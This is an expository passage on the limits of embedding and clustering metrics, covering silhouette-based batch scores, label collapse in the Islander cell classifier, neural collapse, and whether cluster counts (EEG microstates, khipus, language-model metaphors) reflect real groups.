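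Rautenstrauch and Ohler found this preference for compact, round groups in simulations. They used the customary rescaled score, (silhouette + 1) / 2, where 0.5 means the cell types overlap. They compared three embeddings that all separated two cell types and were equally good biologically, but differed in the shape of the groups and the distance between them. The scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.93.

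Labels can also create groups that no clustering algorithm would produce. If a batch effect splits a cell type into two distant parts, the formula still treats them as one group, and *a* then includes the distances between the parts. In another simulation, Rautenstrauch and Ohler obtained the same rescaled score, 0.65, for three embeddings: one with similar cell types, one with strong batch effects and one with an artificial edge case. A reader could not tell from the score alone whether it reflected a biological similarity or a technical fault.

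### Batches that mix only in pairs

Researchers also use the silhouette to check whether an integration method has removed the batch effects. The groups are now the batches, and overlap is the goal, so they reverse the score. For each cell type, the batch score is the average of

1 − |s|

over its cells, and the final score is the average over cell types. A value of 1 should mean that the batches are completely mixed. Rautenstrauch and Ohler found silhouette-based scores of batch removal in 66 publications in the Nature family of journals alone.

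The flaw is that *b* measures the distance to only the nearest other group. Suppose four batches of one cell type come from two hospitals. Batches 1 and 2 overlap completely, and so do batches 3 and 4, but the two pairs are 100 units apart. If each cell is on average 1 unit from the other cells in its batch and 1 unit from those in the overlapping batch, then *a* = *b* = 1, the silhouette is 0 and the batch score is 1, the best possible. The score would be the same if the pairs were 1,000 units apart.

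Rautenstrauch and Ohler call this the nearest-cluster issue. They simulated four batches in two pairs and moved the pairs apart in steps. The batch score, where higher is better, was 0.98 both without a batch effect and with a strong one, but 0.96 with a mild one.

An older version of the score groups all cells in a batch together, regardless of type. If each batch contains several distant cell types, the distances between types dominate both *a* and *b*, so the two are nearly equal whether or not the batches mix. In a simulation with three cell types, an integrated and an unintegrated embedding scored within 0.02 of each other. Rautenstrauch and Ohler advise against using this version at all.

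### Wrong rankings on real cells

Batches in nested groups are common in practice, because samples from one laboratory usually resemble each other more than samples from another. Rautenstrauch and Ohler noticed the problem in bone marrow data from a 2021 competition, in which the differences between sites were larger than those between donors at one site. For a simple test they chose 24,704 cells in four batches from two sites, and compared four embeddings with increasingly strong integration. They ran similar tests on two large cell atlases:

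| Data | Order by batch silhouette | Order by cell-type silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow, 4 batches | Wrong, with higher scores for some worse embeddings | Almost no difference between no integration and weak integration |
| Lung, 584,944 cells from 14 data sets | Right, but with small differences | Little difference between weak and full integration |
| Breast, 51,367 cells from 82 donors | Reversed, with the worst embedding first | Right |

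The cell-type silhouette did rank the embeddings in the expected order on the breast data, where the cell types are well separated and batch effects are limited. But a researcher would not know in advance whether a new data set is this easy.

The correct ranking of embeddings in these tests is partly a matter of judgement. Nobody knows the perfect embedding of real cells, so Rautenstrauch and Ohler relied on the known strength of each integration method and on two-dimensional maps of the results. They used only healthy samples and treated differences between donors as noise, although some are biological. The main failure does not depend on this judgement, because it also occurs in simulations and follows from the formula.

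Rautenstrauch and Ohler repair the batch score by redefining *b* as the average distance to the cells of all other batches. In the example with two hospitals and batches of equal size, *b* becomes (1 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 67. The silhouette rises from 0 to 66/67, and the batch score falls from 1 to about 0.01. They also replace ordinary distance with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors. Cosine distance separated good embeddings from bad ones more clearly. They call the result BRAS, for batch-removal-adapted silhouette.

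Another option, CiLISI, looks at each cell's neighbourhood within its cell type and estimates how many batches are mixed there. If the batches make up shares *p₁*, *p₂* and so on of the neighbours, it uses the inverse Simpson's index,

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Four evenly mixed batches give a LISI score of 4, while four that mix only in pairs give 2, so the score distinguishes partial from full mixing. BRAS and CiLISI ranked all the real and simulated embeddings correctly, but their values differed considerably on the lung data because CiLISI is more sensitive to local differences in how batches mix.

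A good batch score is not enough, since a method could mix the batches perfectly by erasing all biological differences. When Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated such overcorrected data, ARI detected the loss of the cell types. They therefore recommend pairing a batch score with a label-agreement score. *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* (2026) concludes that each existing metric captures only part of integration quality, and proposes another.

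### Evidence in favour of the scores

A large study of image encoders is more favourable to the silhouette. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, took encoders trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and clustered their embeddings of 26 data sets. The silhouette of the clusters correlated strongly with their AMI for the true labels. The correlation was stronger after UMAP, a method designed to compress vectors into fewer dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together.

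This finding doesn't contradict the failures on cells, because Lowe and colleagues computed the silhouette on clusters that an algorithm had found, not on external labels. Clustering algorithms rarely put widely separated groups of points in the same cluster. UMAP probably helps because it tends to turn neighbourhoods into compact groups, which suit the silhouette formula.

The correlation is also weaker evidence for ranking encoders than it appears, because it pools data sets of very different difficulty. Four ResNet-50 encoders had average AMIs of 0.07 to 0.12 on iNaturalist (plant and animal species) and 0.70 to 0.82 on MNIST (handwritten digits). A score that only distinguished easy data sets from hard ones would correlate well with AMI over the pooled data, even if it could not identify the best encoder for any single data set.

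The relation between the silhouette and AMI did not hold for networks with random weights. Lowe and colleagues suggest that embeddings from untrained networks form a shapeless cloud, and that training moves them onto a low-dimensional curved surface. They therefore warn against using the silhouette early in training and recommend checking it against AMI on a small labelled sample. An earlier study that tracked encoders through training found the silhouette inconsistent.

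AMI scores should also be compared with an untrained baseline, because an AMI of zero represents random groups. On MNIST, clusters of the raw pixels had an average AMI of 0.54, and clusters from an untrained ResNet-50 had 0.37. The trained encoders scored 0.70 to 0.82, so training added much less than a comparison with zero would suggest. On most of the other data sets, the untrained scores were close to zero.

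The cell data also provide evidence for the label-agreement scores. ARI and NMI both ranked the embeddings as Rautenstrauch and Ohler expected, on the real and the simulated data. For NMI this may seem surprising, but its bias depends on how many clusters there are for the amount of data. With *R* clusters, *C* classes and *N* items, the mutual information that arises by chance is roughly

(R − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

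as long as the clusters and classes are large. The bone marrow test had 24,704 cells of 22 types. If an algorithm found 30 clusters, chance would contribute about 0.02 bits, which is negligible next to entropies of several bits. Splitting real cell types into smaller clusters would not help either, because it raises *H(C)* and so lowers NMI.

iNaturalist is at the other extreme, with 100,000 test images of 10,000 species. Random groups of ten images would almost always contain ten different species. Knowing an image's group would still narrow its species from 10,000 candidates to ten, so chance alone would produce an NMI of

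log 1,000 / log 10,000 = 0.75

On such data, NMI could easily rank an encoder that leads to many tiny clusters above a better one. Lowe and colleagues used AMI for this reason.

The design of the cell experiments also protected the ranking from bias. Rautenstrauch and Ohler applied the same clustering algorithm to every embedding, tried the same range of settings and kept the setting whose clusters agreed best with the labels. A bias that affects all embeddings about equally does not change their order. But because they used the labels to choose the setting, each score is an upper limit, and a biologist without labels may get much worse clusters from the same embedding.

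Even an unbiased score ranks embeddings only for one set of labels. ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of everyday objects, such as cartoons, graffiti and origami, and each image has one label for the object and another for the art form. Lowe and colleagues scored the same clusters against both:

| ResNet-50 encoder | AMI for objects | AMI for art forms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with class labels | 0.34 | 0.19 |
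| Trained without labels (DINO) | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The encoder trained with class labels groups images by object better than DINO does, but DINO groups them better by art form. Neither ranking is wrong, but a researcher with only the object labels would conclude that DINO's clusters were worse, when they partly follow a different property of the images. An embedding that scores well on the chosen labels can also lose other structure. *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands* (Wang, Leskovec and Regev, 2025) gives an example in Islander, a network trained to outscore the leading methods for embedding cells.

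## Can a model be trained to the score by collapsing onto the labels?

Biologists score an embedding of cells largely by how well it agrees with cell-type labels. A network trained on those labels can score highly by representing each cell's type and very little else, which is called label collapse. Wang and colleagues built Islander to demonstrate this, but it also happens to some degree in image classifiers not designed to show it.

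### A classifier that wins the benchmark

Islander is a small three-layer classifier. It takes the gene activity of one cell, passes it through hidden layers of 128 and 16 units, and outputs a probability for each cell type. Wang and colleagues trained it to predict the labels, then used the 16 numbers in the second hidden layer as the cell's embedding. They trained it on all the cells they later scored to maximise overfitting.

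The output layer is linear, so it can label every cell confidently only if each cell type has its own region, far from the others. Training therefore produces one compact cluster per cell type. Clustering algorithms find these clusters easily, which brings NMI and ARI close to 1. The silhouette is also high, because it increases as groups become more compact and farther apart.

Most batch scores improve too. An embedding that holds little besides the cell type keeps little information about which laboratory a cell came from, so cells from different laboratories mix. *Benchmarking with scib-metrics*, a discussion on a forum for single-cell software, points out that batch scores would improve if an embedding placed every cell at a single point. Islander comes close to doing this for each cell type separately, which also raises the cell-type scores.

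Wang and colleagues compared Islander with 13 other methods on 11 atlases of human tissue, with 3,510,450 cells in all. The other methods were three general dimension-reduction methods, eight integration methods and two large pretrained networks. They combined 12 metrics into a total score, weighting the seven cell-type metrics at 60% and the five batch metrics at 40%. Islander had the highest total on every atlas.

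On an atlas of the human fetal lung with 144 cell types, Islander's total score was between 0.751 and 0.757 in three runs, while the best of the other methods reached 0.657. Its NMI was 0.999 and its ARI 1.000. It trailed on three of the five batch scores on this atlas, although Wang and colleagues write that it won on all 12 metrics. For example, its score for removing variance due to batches was at most 0.25, compared with 0.68 for scVI, a neural network that does not use cell-type labels.

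### What the islands lost

Real cell types can shade into one another. The fetal lung contains several types of fibroblast, a cell that builds connective tissue, and the atlas's original embedding shows them as a continuum. Islander splits them into separate clusters. The original embedding also shows a gradual progression from cells of younger fetuses to cells of older ones, which Islander obscures.

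The positions of the islands also varied from run to run, especially for small groups of cells. Wang and colleagues looked up the five cell types nearest to airway fibroblasts in each of the three runs. As many as 14 different types appeared among these neighbours, although the runs had almost the same total score. A biologist who used the distances between islands to infer how cell types are related would draw different conclusions from each run.

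The training loss explains why the arrangement can be so arbitrary. For each cell, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the right type. For a given *p*, the loss is the same whether the network mistakes an airway fibroblast for another fibroblast or for an immune cell. Similar inputs may still end up close together, but the labels do nothing to bring clusters of related cell types together.

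### Scoring the same embedding with broader labels

If the islands are scattered arbitrarily, broader labels should reveal it. The atlas's authors had also sorted the cells into 14 broad types, and Wang and colleagues used these to score the same embeddings again without retraining Islander. Where they had run a method on two selections of genes, the middle column gives the higher total:

| Embedding | Total with 144 types | Total with 14 broad types |
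|---|---|---|
| Islander, best of three runs | 0.757 | 0.523 |
| scPoli, an integration method that uses labels | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| scVI | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.570 | 0.557 |
| Atlas authors' embedding | 0.607 | 0.508 |

Islander fell from first place to below PCA, which keeps only the directions in which the cells vary most. Islander's ARI dropped from 1.000 to 0.321 because islands of the same broad type did not group together.

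An embedding can score low with broad labels without having collapsed. The atlas's own embedding preserved the fibroblast continuum but scored even lower than Islander. The size of the drop is more informative. Islander dropped by 0.23 and the atlas's embedding by 0.10, but even this difference needs support from other tests.

### How scGraph compares cell types

Many data sets have no agreed hierarchy of broad and narrow labels. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed scGraph, which checks whether an embedding preserves the distances between cell types found in the original data. The thresholds below come from Genentech's *Islander*, the project's code page:

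1. Leave out batches with fewer than 100 cells and cell types with fewer than 10.
2. In each remaining batch, apply PCA to the 1,000 most variable genes. Treating batches separately keeps a shift between two laboratories from distorting the distances.
3. Find the centre of each cell type after trimming the most extreme 5% of cells on each side, and measure the distances between the centres.
4. Average these distances over the batches to get a reference.
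5. Measure the distances between the same cell types in the embedding under test.
6. For each type, calculate the correlation between its distances in the embedding and its distances in the reference, giving nearby types more weight.
7. Average the correlations over all types.

For *C* cell types, where *d_c* lists the distances from type *c* in the embedding and *r_c* those in the reference, the score is

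scGraph = (1/C) Σ_c weighted correlation(d_c, r_c)

The scGraph score ranges from −1 to 1. Islander had the lowest score on each of the 11 atlases, between −0.34 and 0.36, and scored −0.01 on the fetal lung. The result was similar when Wang and colleagues retrained the methods on only the nine fibroblast types. Islander had the highest total on the older metrics, at 0.79, but its scGraph score was −0.04, compared with 0.42 for the atlas authors' embedding and 0.45 for PCA.

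The weighting in step 6 matters more than Wang and colleagues suggest. They write that it gives a similar ranking to a simple correlation. But in an example on the code page, Islander's correlation is 0.85 with equal weights, higher than the 0.80 of Geneformer, one of the pretrained networks. With the weights, Islander falls to 0.16 and Geneformer to 0.50. So in this example Islander got many of the larger distances roughly right but made errors among close neighbours, which count for more in the weighted score. A third version of the score, based on ranks, also put Islander last.

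Wang and colleagues recommend using scGraph alongside the older metrics. They prefer the older metrics when batches differ mainly for technical reasons, such as when one laboratory measured whole cells and another only their nuclei, because the batches should then be mixed. In the fetal lung atlas, by contrast, batches correspond to stages of development, so a method that mixes them thoroughly may erase real biological differences. Checking how much the distances between cell types vary across batches can help in choosing between the metrics, but large variation may be technical or biological.

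The reference in scGraph comes from PCA, so the score may favour embeddings that resemble PCA. It may also favour the method that helped produce the labels. On the fetal lung, the top method was BBKNN, which had also been used to integrate and annotate the atlas. Wang and colleagues add that scGraph tends to favour embeddings with many dimensions, and that cells with similar functions need not lie close together.

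The score also uses only the centres of the cell types. An embedding that put every cell at its type's centre and arranged the centres as in the reference would score close to 1, even though it had lost all differences between cells of the same type. scGraph cannot detect this kind of collapse, though Wang and colleagues consider it harder to game than the older metrics. *SeuratIntegrate*, an R package for integrating single-cell data, already includes scGraph as a metric.

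### Neural collapse in image classifiers

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho described a similar pattern in ordinary image classifiers. They trained three types of network on seven standard data sets and continued after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. In this late phase, the last layer's representations changed in four ways:

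- The images of each class converged towards a single point, their class average.
- The class averages moved towards equal distances from each other.
- The weights of the output layer lined up with the class averages.
- The network's decision came to match a simple rule, which is to choose the class with the nearest average.

The total variance of the representations is the variance between classes plus the variance within them, and in neural collapse the within-class variance shrinks towards zero.

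When a model collapses all the training images in each class onto a single point, a linear probe for the class looks perfect. Suppose there are ten classes, the overall average is zero and each class average has length 1. In the fully collapsed arrangement, the cosine between any two class averages is −1/9. A probe that uses the class averages as its weights therefore gives every training image a score of 1 for its own class and −1/9 for each of the others. Clustering the images gives an NMI of 1 and a silhouette of 1. Even the reverse R² is 1, because the class labels predict the whole representation. These scores accurately measure the class information, but the representation contains only ten distinct points.

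Training on labels permits this collapse but does not require it. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, proves that a representation supports the best possible predictions if it contains the information the loss requires. Adding other information never removes this ability. A network that represents only the class and one that also represents pose, colour and background can therefore have the same loss.

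*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows what a network has no incentive to learn from broad labels. The loss on narrow labels splits into two parts:

narrow-label loss = broad-label loss + loss within the broad class

If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the right breed two thirds of that, the breed has a probability of 0.6. The network's loss is 0.74 bits, of which 0.15 come from the broad class and 0.58 from the choice of breed. Training only on the label "dog" removes the second term. Islander's training used the narrowest labels available, but those labels did not record a cell's position along a continuum or its stage of development.

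### How complete is the collapse?

Neural collapse is often partial. One measure of collapse is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), this ratio was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits in the 2020 experiments, but more than 1 for a reduced version of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual training time on two image and two text data sets.

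Collapse is also mainly a property of the training examples. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the variance within classes became very small on the training images for many of their networks, but never became negligible on the test images. Scoring an embedding on its own training examples, as in the Islander comparison, therefore tends to exaggerate how compact the classes are. Held-out examples of the same classes would give a fairer score, but a good classifier would still place most of them near their class average.

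Structure within a class can survive even when each class looks like a single point. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog". They trained a network on these five labels until its representations formed five tight groups. They then compressed each group to two dimensions, split it into two clusters and trained a linear probe on the resulting ten labels. The probe assigned more than 93% of the test images to the correct original class, about as well as a network trained on all ten classes. The method required knowing that each group contained two classes, and it used the true labels to match clusters to classes.

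Yang and colleagues found this structure in two architectures but not in a third, VGG. It was also weaker when the merged classes resembled each other. With the official broad classes of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped, while buses and trains remained separate from them. Closely related cell types may be similarly difficult.

Very broad labels can also produce useful representations. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks on a few classes, each containing hundreds of thousands of varied images, and still found that their representations aligned with human ones. So the number of labels alone does not determine how much information a network discards.

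### Class separation and transfer to new classes

Collapse matters most when someone uses the embedding for classes that were not in the training labels. Early evidence comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different loss functions and measured class separation as

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance between all images)

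using cosine distance. This R² is not the score of a probe. It is 1 if every class is a single point and 0 if the classes are as spread out as the data as a whole. Kornblith and colleagues then froze the networks and trained linear probes on eight other image collections. The table gives results for four of the losses and three of the collections:

| Loss | Class separation | ImageNet accuracy | Food | Cars | Pets |
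|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (softmax) | 0.35 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.42 | 77.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.64 | 77.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.85 | 77.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

All the alternative losses separated the classes more than the standard loss, and nearly all of them improved ImageNet accuracy significantly. But the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the new datasets was −0.93. A researcher who chose an encoder by its ImageNet accuracy or the compactness of its classes would often have picked one that did worse on other tasks.

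Different losses may differ in more than class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature setting of one loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6%, but accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. This is stronger evidence that the network had discarded differences within the ImageNet classes that were needed to tell cars apart.

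The pets collection is an exception, because somewhat greater class separation helped there. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Greater separation also helped when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the output layer for the original ImageNet classes from limited data. They describe the separated representations as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. The choice of loss made little difference when they retrained the whole network on each new task, because it had mainly affected the last few layers, which retraining changes anyway.

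In later work, Hui and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two broad classes, then retrained them on the original narrow ones. Networks saved at a more collapsed stage reached lower accuracy on the new task. Those networks had also trained for longer, which may have other effects, so this comparison does not isolate collapse as well as the temperature experiment does.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that collapse also helps a network detect images that belong to none of its training classes. They built networks with a less collapsed encoder followed by a more collapsed block of layers, and tested both parts on eight new image collections. In VGG17, a probe for the new classes had an error rate of 42% on the encoder and 66% on the collapsed block. But detection using the collapsed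 block misclassified 65% of unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 88% for the encoder.

The two parts differ in depth as well as in collapse, so depth may explain some of the gap. Compared with ordinary networks, the new design lowered the transfer error from 49.5% to 41.9% in VGG17, but only from 52.7% to 52.6% in a small vision transformer.

Whether low variance within classes is harmful also depends on the directions in which it is low. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies encoders trained without labels and tested on new classes with only a few examples each. It argues that variance needs to be low only along the directions that separate the new classes. An encoder can therefore form compact groups for one task and keep the variation that other tasks need.

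### When training on labels is legitimate

Wang and colleagues designed Islander to expose the metrics' weaknesses, and they advise against using it for integration. Other methods train on cell-type labels without aiming to exploit the metrics, but they also benefit from them. On the fetal lung data, scPoli, scANVI and scGen had the highest total scores after Islander, and all three use labels. The best method without labels was scVI. The label-trained methods may represent cell types better, but a score computed from the training labels cannot distinguish this from collapse.

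This affects the choice of methods for new atlases. *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers* chose scANVI using such a benchmark, with the same 60–40 weighting. This may well have been a good choice, since a method can use labels without collapsing onto them. On the fetal lung, scANVI scored higher than scVI on scGraph (0.59 against 0.50). The loss also matters. Wang and colleagues trained Islander's architecture with a triplet loss, which only requires a cell to be closer to cells of its own type than to others, and found a more biologically plausible arrangement.

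Label-trained embeddings are appropriate when the labels are what the user needs. *scDREAMER for atlas-level integration of single-cell datasets using deep generative model* describes a supervised method that had top scores for NMI, ARI and silhouette. It also accurately predicted the types of unlabeled cells (macro F1 of 0.86 to 0.9) when 10% to 50% of the labels were missing. Such predictions are useful, and researchers can test them on cells whose labels they have withheld. Experiments by Harun and colleagues show that detecting unfamiliar inputs is another legitimate use.

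The case for training on labels is weaker when the goal is to discover new cell types, trace development or compare distances between types, because the labels do not contain this information. Errors in the labels can also carry over into the embedding. *A Benchmark of Semi-Supervised scRNA-seq Integration Methods in Real-World Scenarios* compared five methods that use labels with five that do not. The methods that use labels benefited from perfect labels, but their performance fell sharply when labels were missing or wrong. None consistently beat the best method that does not use labels.

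### Tests that expose collapse

Researchers can look for collapse with four tests, each of which has its own weakness:

- **Coarser labels** test whether related classes lie near each other. The broader labels have to be absent from training too, since a network trained on both levels could learn to arrange its islands accordingly.
- **Held-out classes** test whether the embedding is useful beyond its training labels. The researcher removes some classes before training and then probes or clusters them. Hui and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a network collapses ten equally common classes into two groups of five. No probe on the two remaining points could identify more than 20% of the original classes. Poor results can also mean that the new classes are hard to distinguish, so the test needs a comparison with an encoder trained without labels.
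- **Structure within a class** requires a property that varies among its members, such as the developmental week of cells of one type. A probe can find this property even if very little variance remains, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Measuring how much of the variance lies within classes shows whether distances and clusters could still reflect it.
- **Agreement across runs** requires training the network several times from different random starts and comparing each class's nearest neighbours. Disagreement means that the arrangement is partly arbitrary. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a batch effect in the data could produce the same wrong neighbours every time.

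## Does the number of clusters found mean anything?

Islander produced one compact cluster for each cell type because its training labels required it. Without labels, researchers often treat the number of clusters as a discovery. They may report that brain activity switches between four states, or that language models produce only two ideas about a subject. Such claims assume that the data fall into separate groups, but most clustering procedures return a number of clusters even when the data do not.

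### From embeddings to a count

A researcher who wants to count the ideas in 750 short texts usually turns each text into a vector with an embedding model, groups the vectors with an algorithm and chooses how many groups to keep. She often compresses the vectors to fewer dimensions before grouping them. Each step affects the count, including the embedding, which determines which texts are close together and may reflect their length or layout as well as their ideas.

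K-means divides any data into as many groups as the researcher requests. *REFACTOR-VLA* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) used it to cluster fragments of a robot's movements and set the number of clusters to the number of tasks in each benchmark. That makes sense for checking whether the clusters match the tasks, but the number of clusters is then an input, not a result. Three other methods determine the number from the data.

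One is to fit a model that assumes *K* round groups, for many values of *K*, and keep the value with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

*L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, *p* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of texts. Adding groups improves the fit, but the second term penalises the extra parameters. Several round groups may still fit a long or curved group better than one round group does, and each then counts as a cluster under BIC.

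The count also tends to grow with the amount of data. In 128 dimensions, each additional group adds about 129 parameters, which raises BIC by 129 × ln 750 = 854 for 750 texts and by 990 for 2,150 texts. If splitting a group lowers −2 ln *L* by an average of 1 per text, the total reduction is smaller than this penalty with 750 texts but larger with 2,150, so only the larger sample justifies the split.

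HDBSCAN finds dense regions by linking points that are closer than some distance, then shrinking that distance step by step so that the data break into groups. The groups that persist over the widest range of distances become the clusters, and points in sparse regions remain unassigned as noise. The researcher chooses the minimum cluster size, not the number of clusters. If she sets the minimum to 50, an idea that occurs in 40 texts cannot form a cluster.

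The eigengap method links each text to its nearest neighbours, for example the closest 20, and calculates the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes this network. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the network, and pieces joined by only a few links give values just above zero. If the eigenvalues start with 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.35 and 0.38, the large jump after the third suggests three clusters. In real data the values often rise gradually, but one jump will still be the largest, so the method gives a number of clusters even when no gap stands out.

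### Stable clusters in a continuous shape

Suppose 1,000 points are evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 100. K-means with four clusters places the centres near 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 from almost any starting position. The centres are stable because the ends of the line determine where they go, not because there are four groups. Cutting the line in the middle gives two clusters with an average silhouette of 0.63, although there is no gap between them.

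Von Wegner and Hermann (2026), in *Clustering without clusters*, found the same problem in a method for analysing brain recordings. Researchers often cluster snapshots of EEG, the electrical activity measured on the scalp, into "microstates". Some choose the number of microstates with a "meta-criterion", which takes the median of the numbers given by seven measures of cluster quality. Von Wegner and Hermann applied it to four simulated systems whose states form a single connected shape. One was a model of two populations of neurons whose activity runs around a closed ring.

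In 50 simulations of each system, the meta-criterion typically gave an optimum of four to eight clusters. The cluster centres also fell in much the same places each time, far more consistently than randomly chosen points on the shape would. A clear optimum and reproducible centres had been the two main arguments that microstates are real clusters, but these simulations produced both from data without clusters.

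The method partly determines this result. The version of the meta-criterion that von Wegner and Hermann tested gives every cluster count below four a score of zero, so it could not have selected a single cluster.

On real EEG recordings, the meta-criterion chose five clusters, while HDBSCAN found only one in 125,000 snapshots from 50 people. HDBSCAN's result is evidence against well-separated microstates, but it doesn't rule out overlapping ones, because overlapping groups can also form one connected cloud. Von Wegner and Hermann call their evidence preliminary and add that dividing a continuum into regions can still help describe it, as long as we don't treat the number of regions as a fact about the brain.

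### Gaps that appear only on the map

Researchers often cluster a two-dimensional map of the data instead of the original vectors. UMAP and t-SNE, two similar methods for making these maps, first link each point to its near neighbours in the original space. They then pull linked points together on the map and push unlinked points apart, which can turn small gaps into large ones. If the researcher sets the number of neighbours too low, one group may also split into several.

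Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, evaluate the links separately from the drawing. Their method needs labels for the expected groups. A point's precision is the share of its total link strength that goes to points with the same label, and its recall is the share of the other points with that label that it is linked to. For example, if a point has ten equally strong links and seven go to the 100 other points in its group, its precision is 0.7 and its recall is 0.07. If precision is low, the links mix the groups, and changing the drawing won't fix that. If the links follow the labels but the drawing does not, the problem is in the drawing.

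A map can make clusters look far more distinct than they are. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (Contreras, 2026) analysed records of 619 khipus, the knotted cords the Inka Empire used for accounts. Each record had 27 features, such as the number of cords and the direction of their twist. These features are hand-made rather than learned, but the procedure is the usual one. HDBSCAN found three clusters on a UMAP map. Their silhouette score was 0.82 on the map but only 0.06 in the original 27 dimensions.

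As a null baseline, Contreras shuffled each feature separately among the khipus, which keeps each feature's values but destroys the relations between features. Contreras then ran the same UMAP and HDBSCAN procedure on 1,000 shuffled copies. On the UMAP map, about 16% of the copies had a silhouette score at least as high as the real data's 0.82, so that score was not unusual. In the original dimensions, about 95% of the copies scored at least as high as the real data.

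The choice of baseline matters here too. Contreras also drew artificial data from a single normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real features. In 27 dimensions, the real data had a significantly higher silhouette score than the artificial data (p = 0.036). Contreras attributes this to the real features being skewed and having many zeros, properties that shuffling preserves but a normal distribution lacks.

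The three clusters mostly reflected how completely people had recorded the khipus. In the smallest cluster, for instance, no cord had a recorded twist direction. A small decision tree that used only the completeness of each record predicted the right cluster for 91% of khipus, compared with 72% for always choosing the largest cluster. When Contreras excluded poorly documented khipus, the number of clusters was 3, 8 or 10, depending on how strict the exclusion was. Contreras withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that the clusters were types of khipu.

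### Testing the procedure on pure noise

Another baseline is random noise. In *Dissecting stellar populations with manifold learning*, Neitzel, Campante and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of stars with a common origin, using the stars' ages, motions and chemical composition. They generated 1,000 data sets of random noise with the same five dimensions, mapped each with UMAP and tuned HDBSCAN to find the most persistent clusters. They then accepted clusters in the star data only if their persistence exceeded that of 99.7% of the noise results.

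The stars came from a simulated galaxy, so Neitzel and colleagues could check the result. Without measurement errors, HDBSCAN divided the disc stars into two groups, which broadly matched an older and a younger population. With realistic errors added, HDBSCAN still proposed two groups, but they failed the noise test and the researchers merged them, although both populations still existed in the simulation. Real groups can therefore fail a noise test when the data do not show them clearly enough.

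A noise test is fair only if the researcher applies every tuning and selection step to the noise as well as the real data. Neitzel and colleagues did tune HDBSCAN on the noise, which matters because tuning raises persistence. But to divide the disc, they drew 100 maps, took those with the most common number of clusters, and kept the one with the highest persistence. They don't describe doing this for the noise, so the real data may have had an advantage.

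Passing the test also does not establish that the data contain separate groups, since a ring or a curved band differs greatly from random noise too. Shuffled features have the same limitation as a baseline, because shuffling destroys continuous relations along with any clusters. Simulated continuous shapes, like those of von Wegner and Hermann, are a better baseline when the alternative to clusters is a continuum.

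### Do language models have two metaphors for time?

A recent dispute about language models shows how much the number of clusters can depend on the method. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to open-ended requests and found that different models often produce similar ones. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 answers seemed to form two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The paper's October 2026 revision calls them visual clusters.

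Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 mostly newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They asked for metaphors about time and eleven other topics, such as love, food and the Internet, and collected 750 answers on each.

The original plot used PCA to show the two directions with the most variance. In the new data, these directions together held only 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model. The plot therefore leaves out most of the differences between answers, but that doesn't rule out two clusters. If two groups lie at −1 and 1 along one direction, and 200 other directions each add a variance of 0.02, the groups do not overlap, yet the direction that separates them holds only 20% of the variance. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat the variance shares as evidence only against two tight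 clusters.

They then counted clusters with all three methods, using embeddings shortened to 128 numbers. They also repeated the count on answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them:

| Answers | BIC | HDBSCAN | Eigengap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, range over twelve topics | 22–41 | 6–17 | 4–23 |
| 15 models, time only | 31 | 11 | 14 |
| 43 models from the original study, time | 42 | 5 | 4 |
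| 15 of those 43 models at a time | 16–18 | 2–3 | 1–3 |

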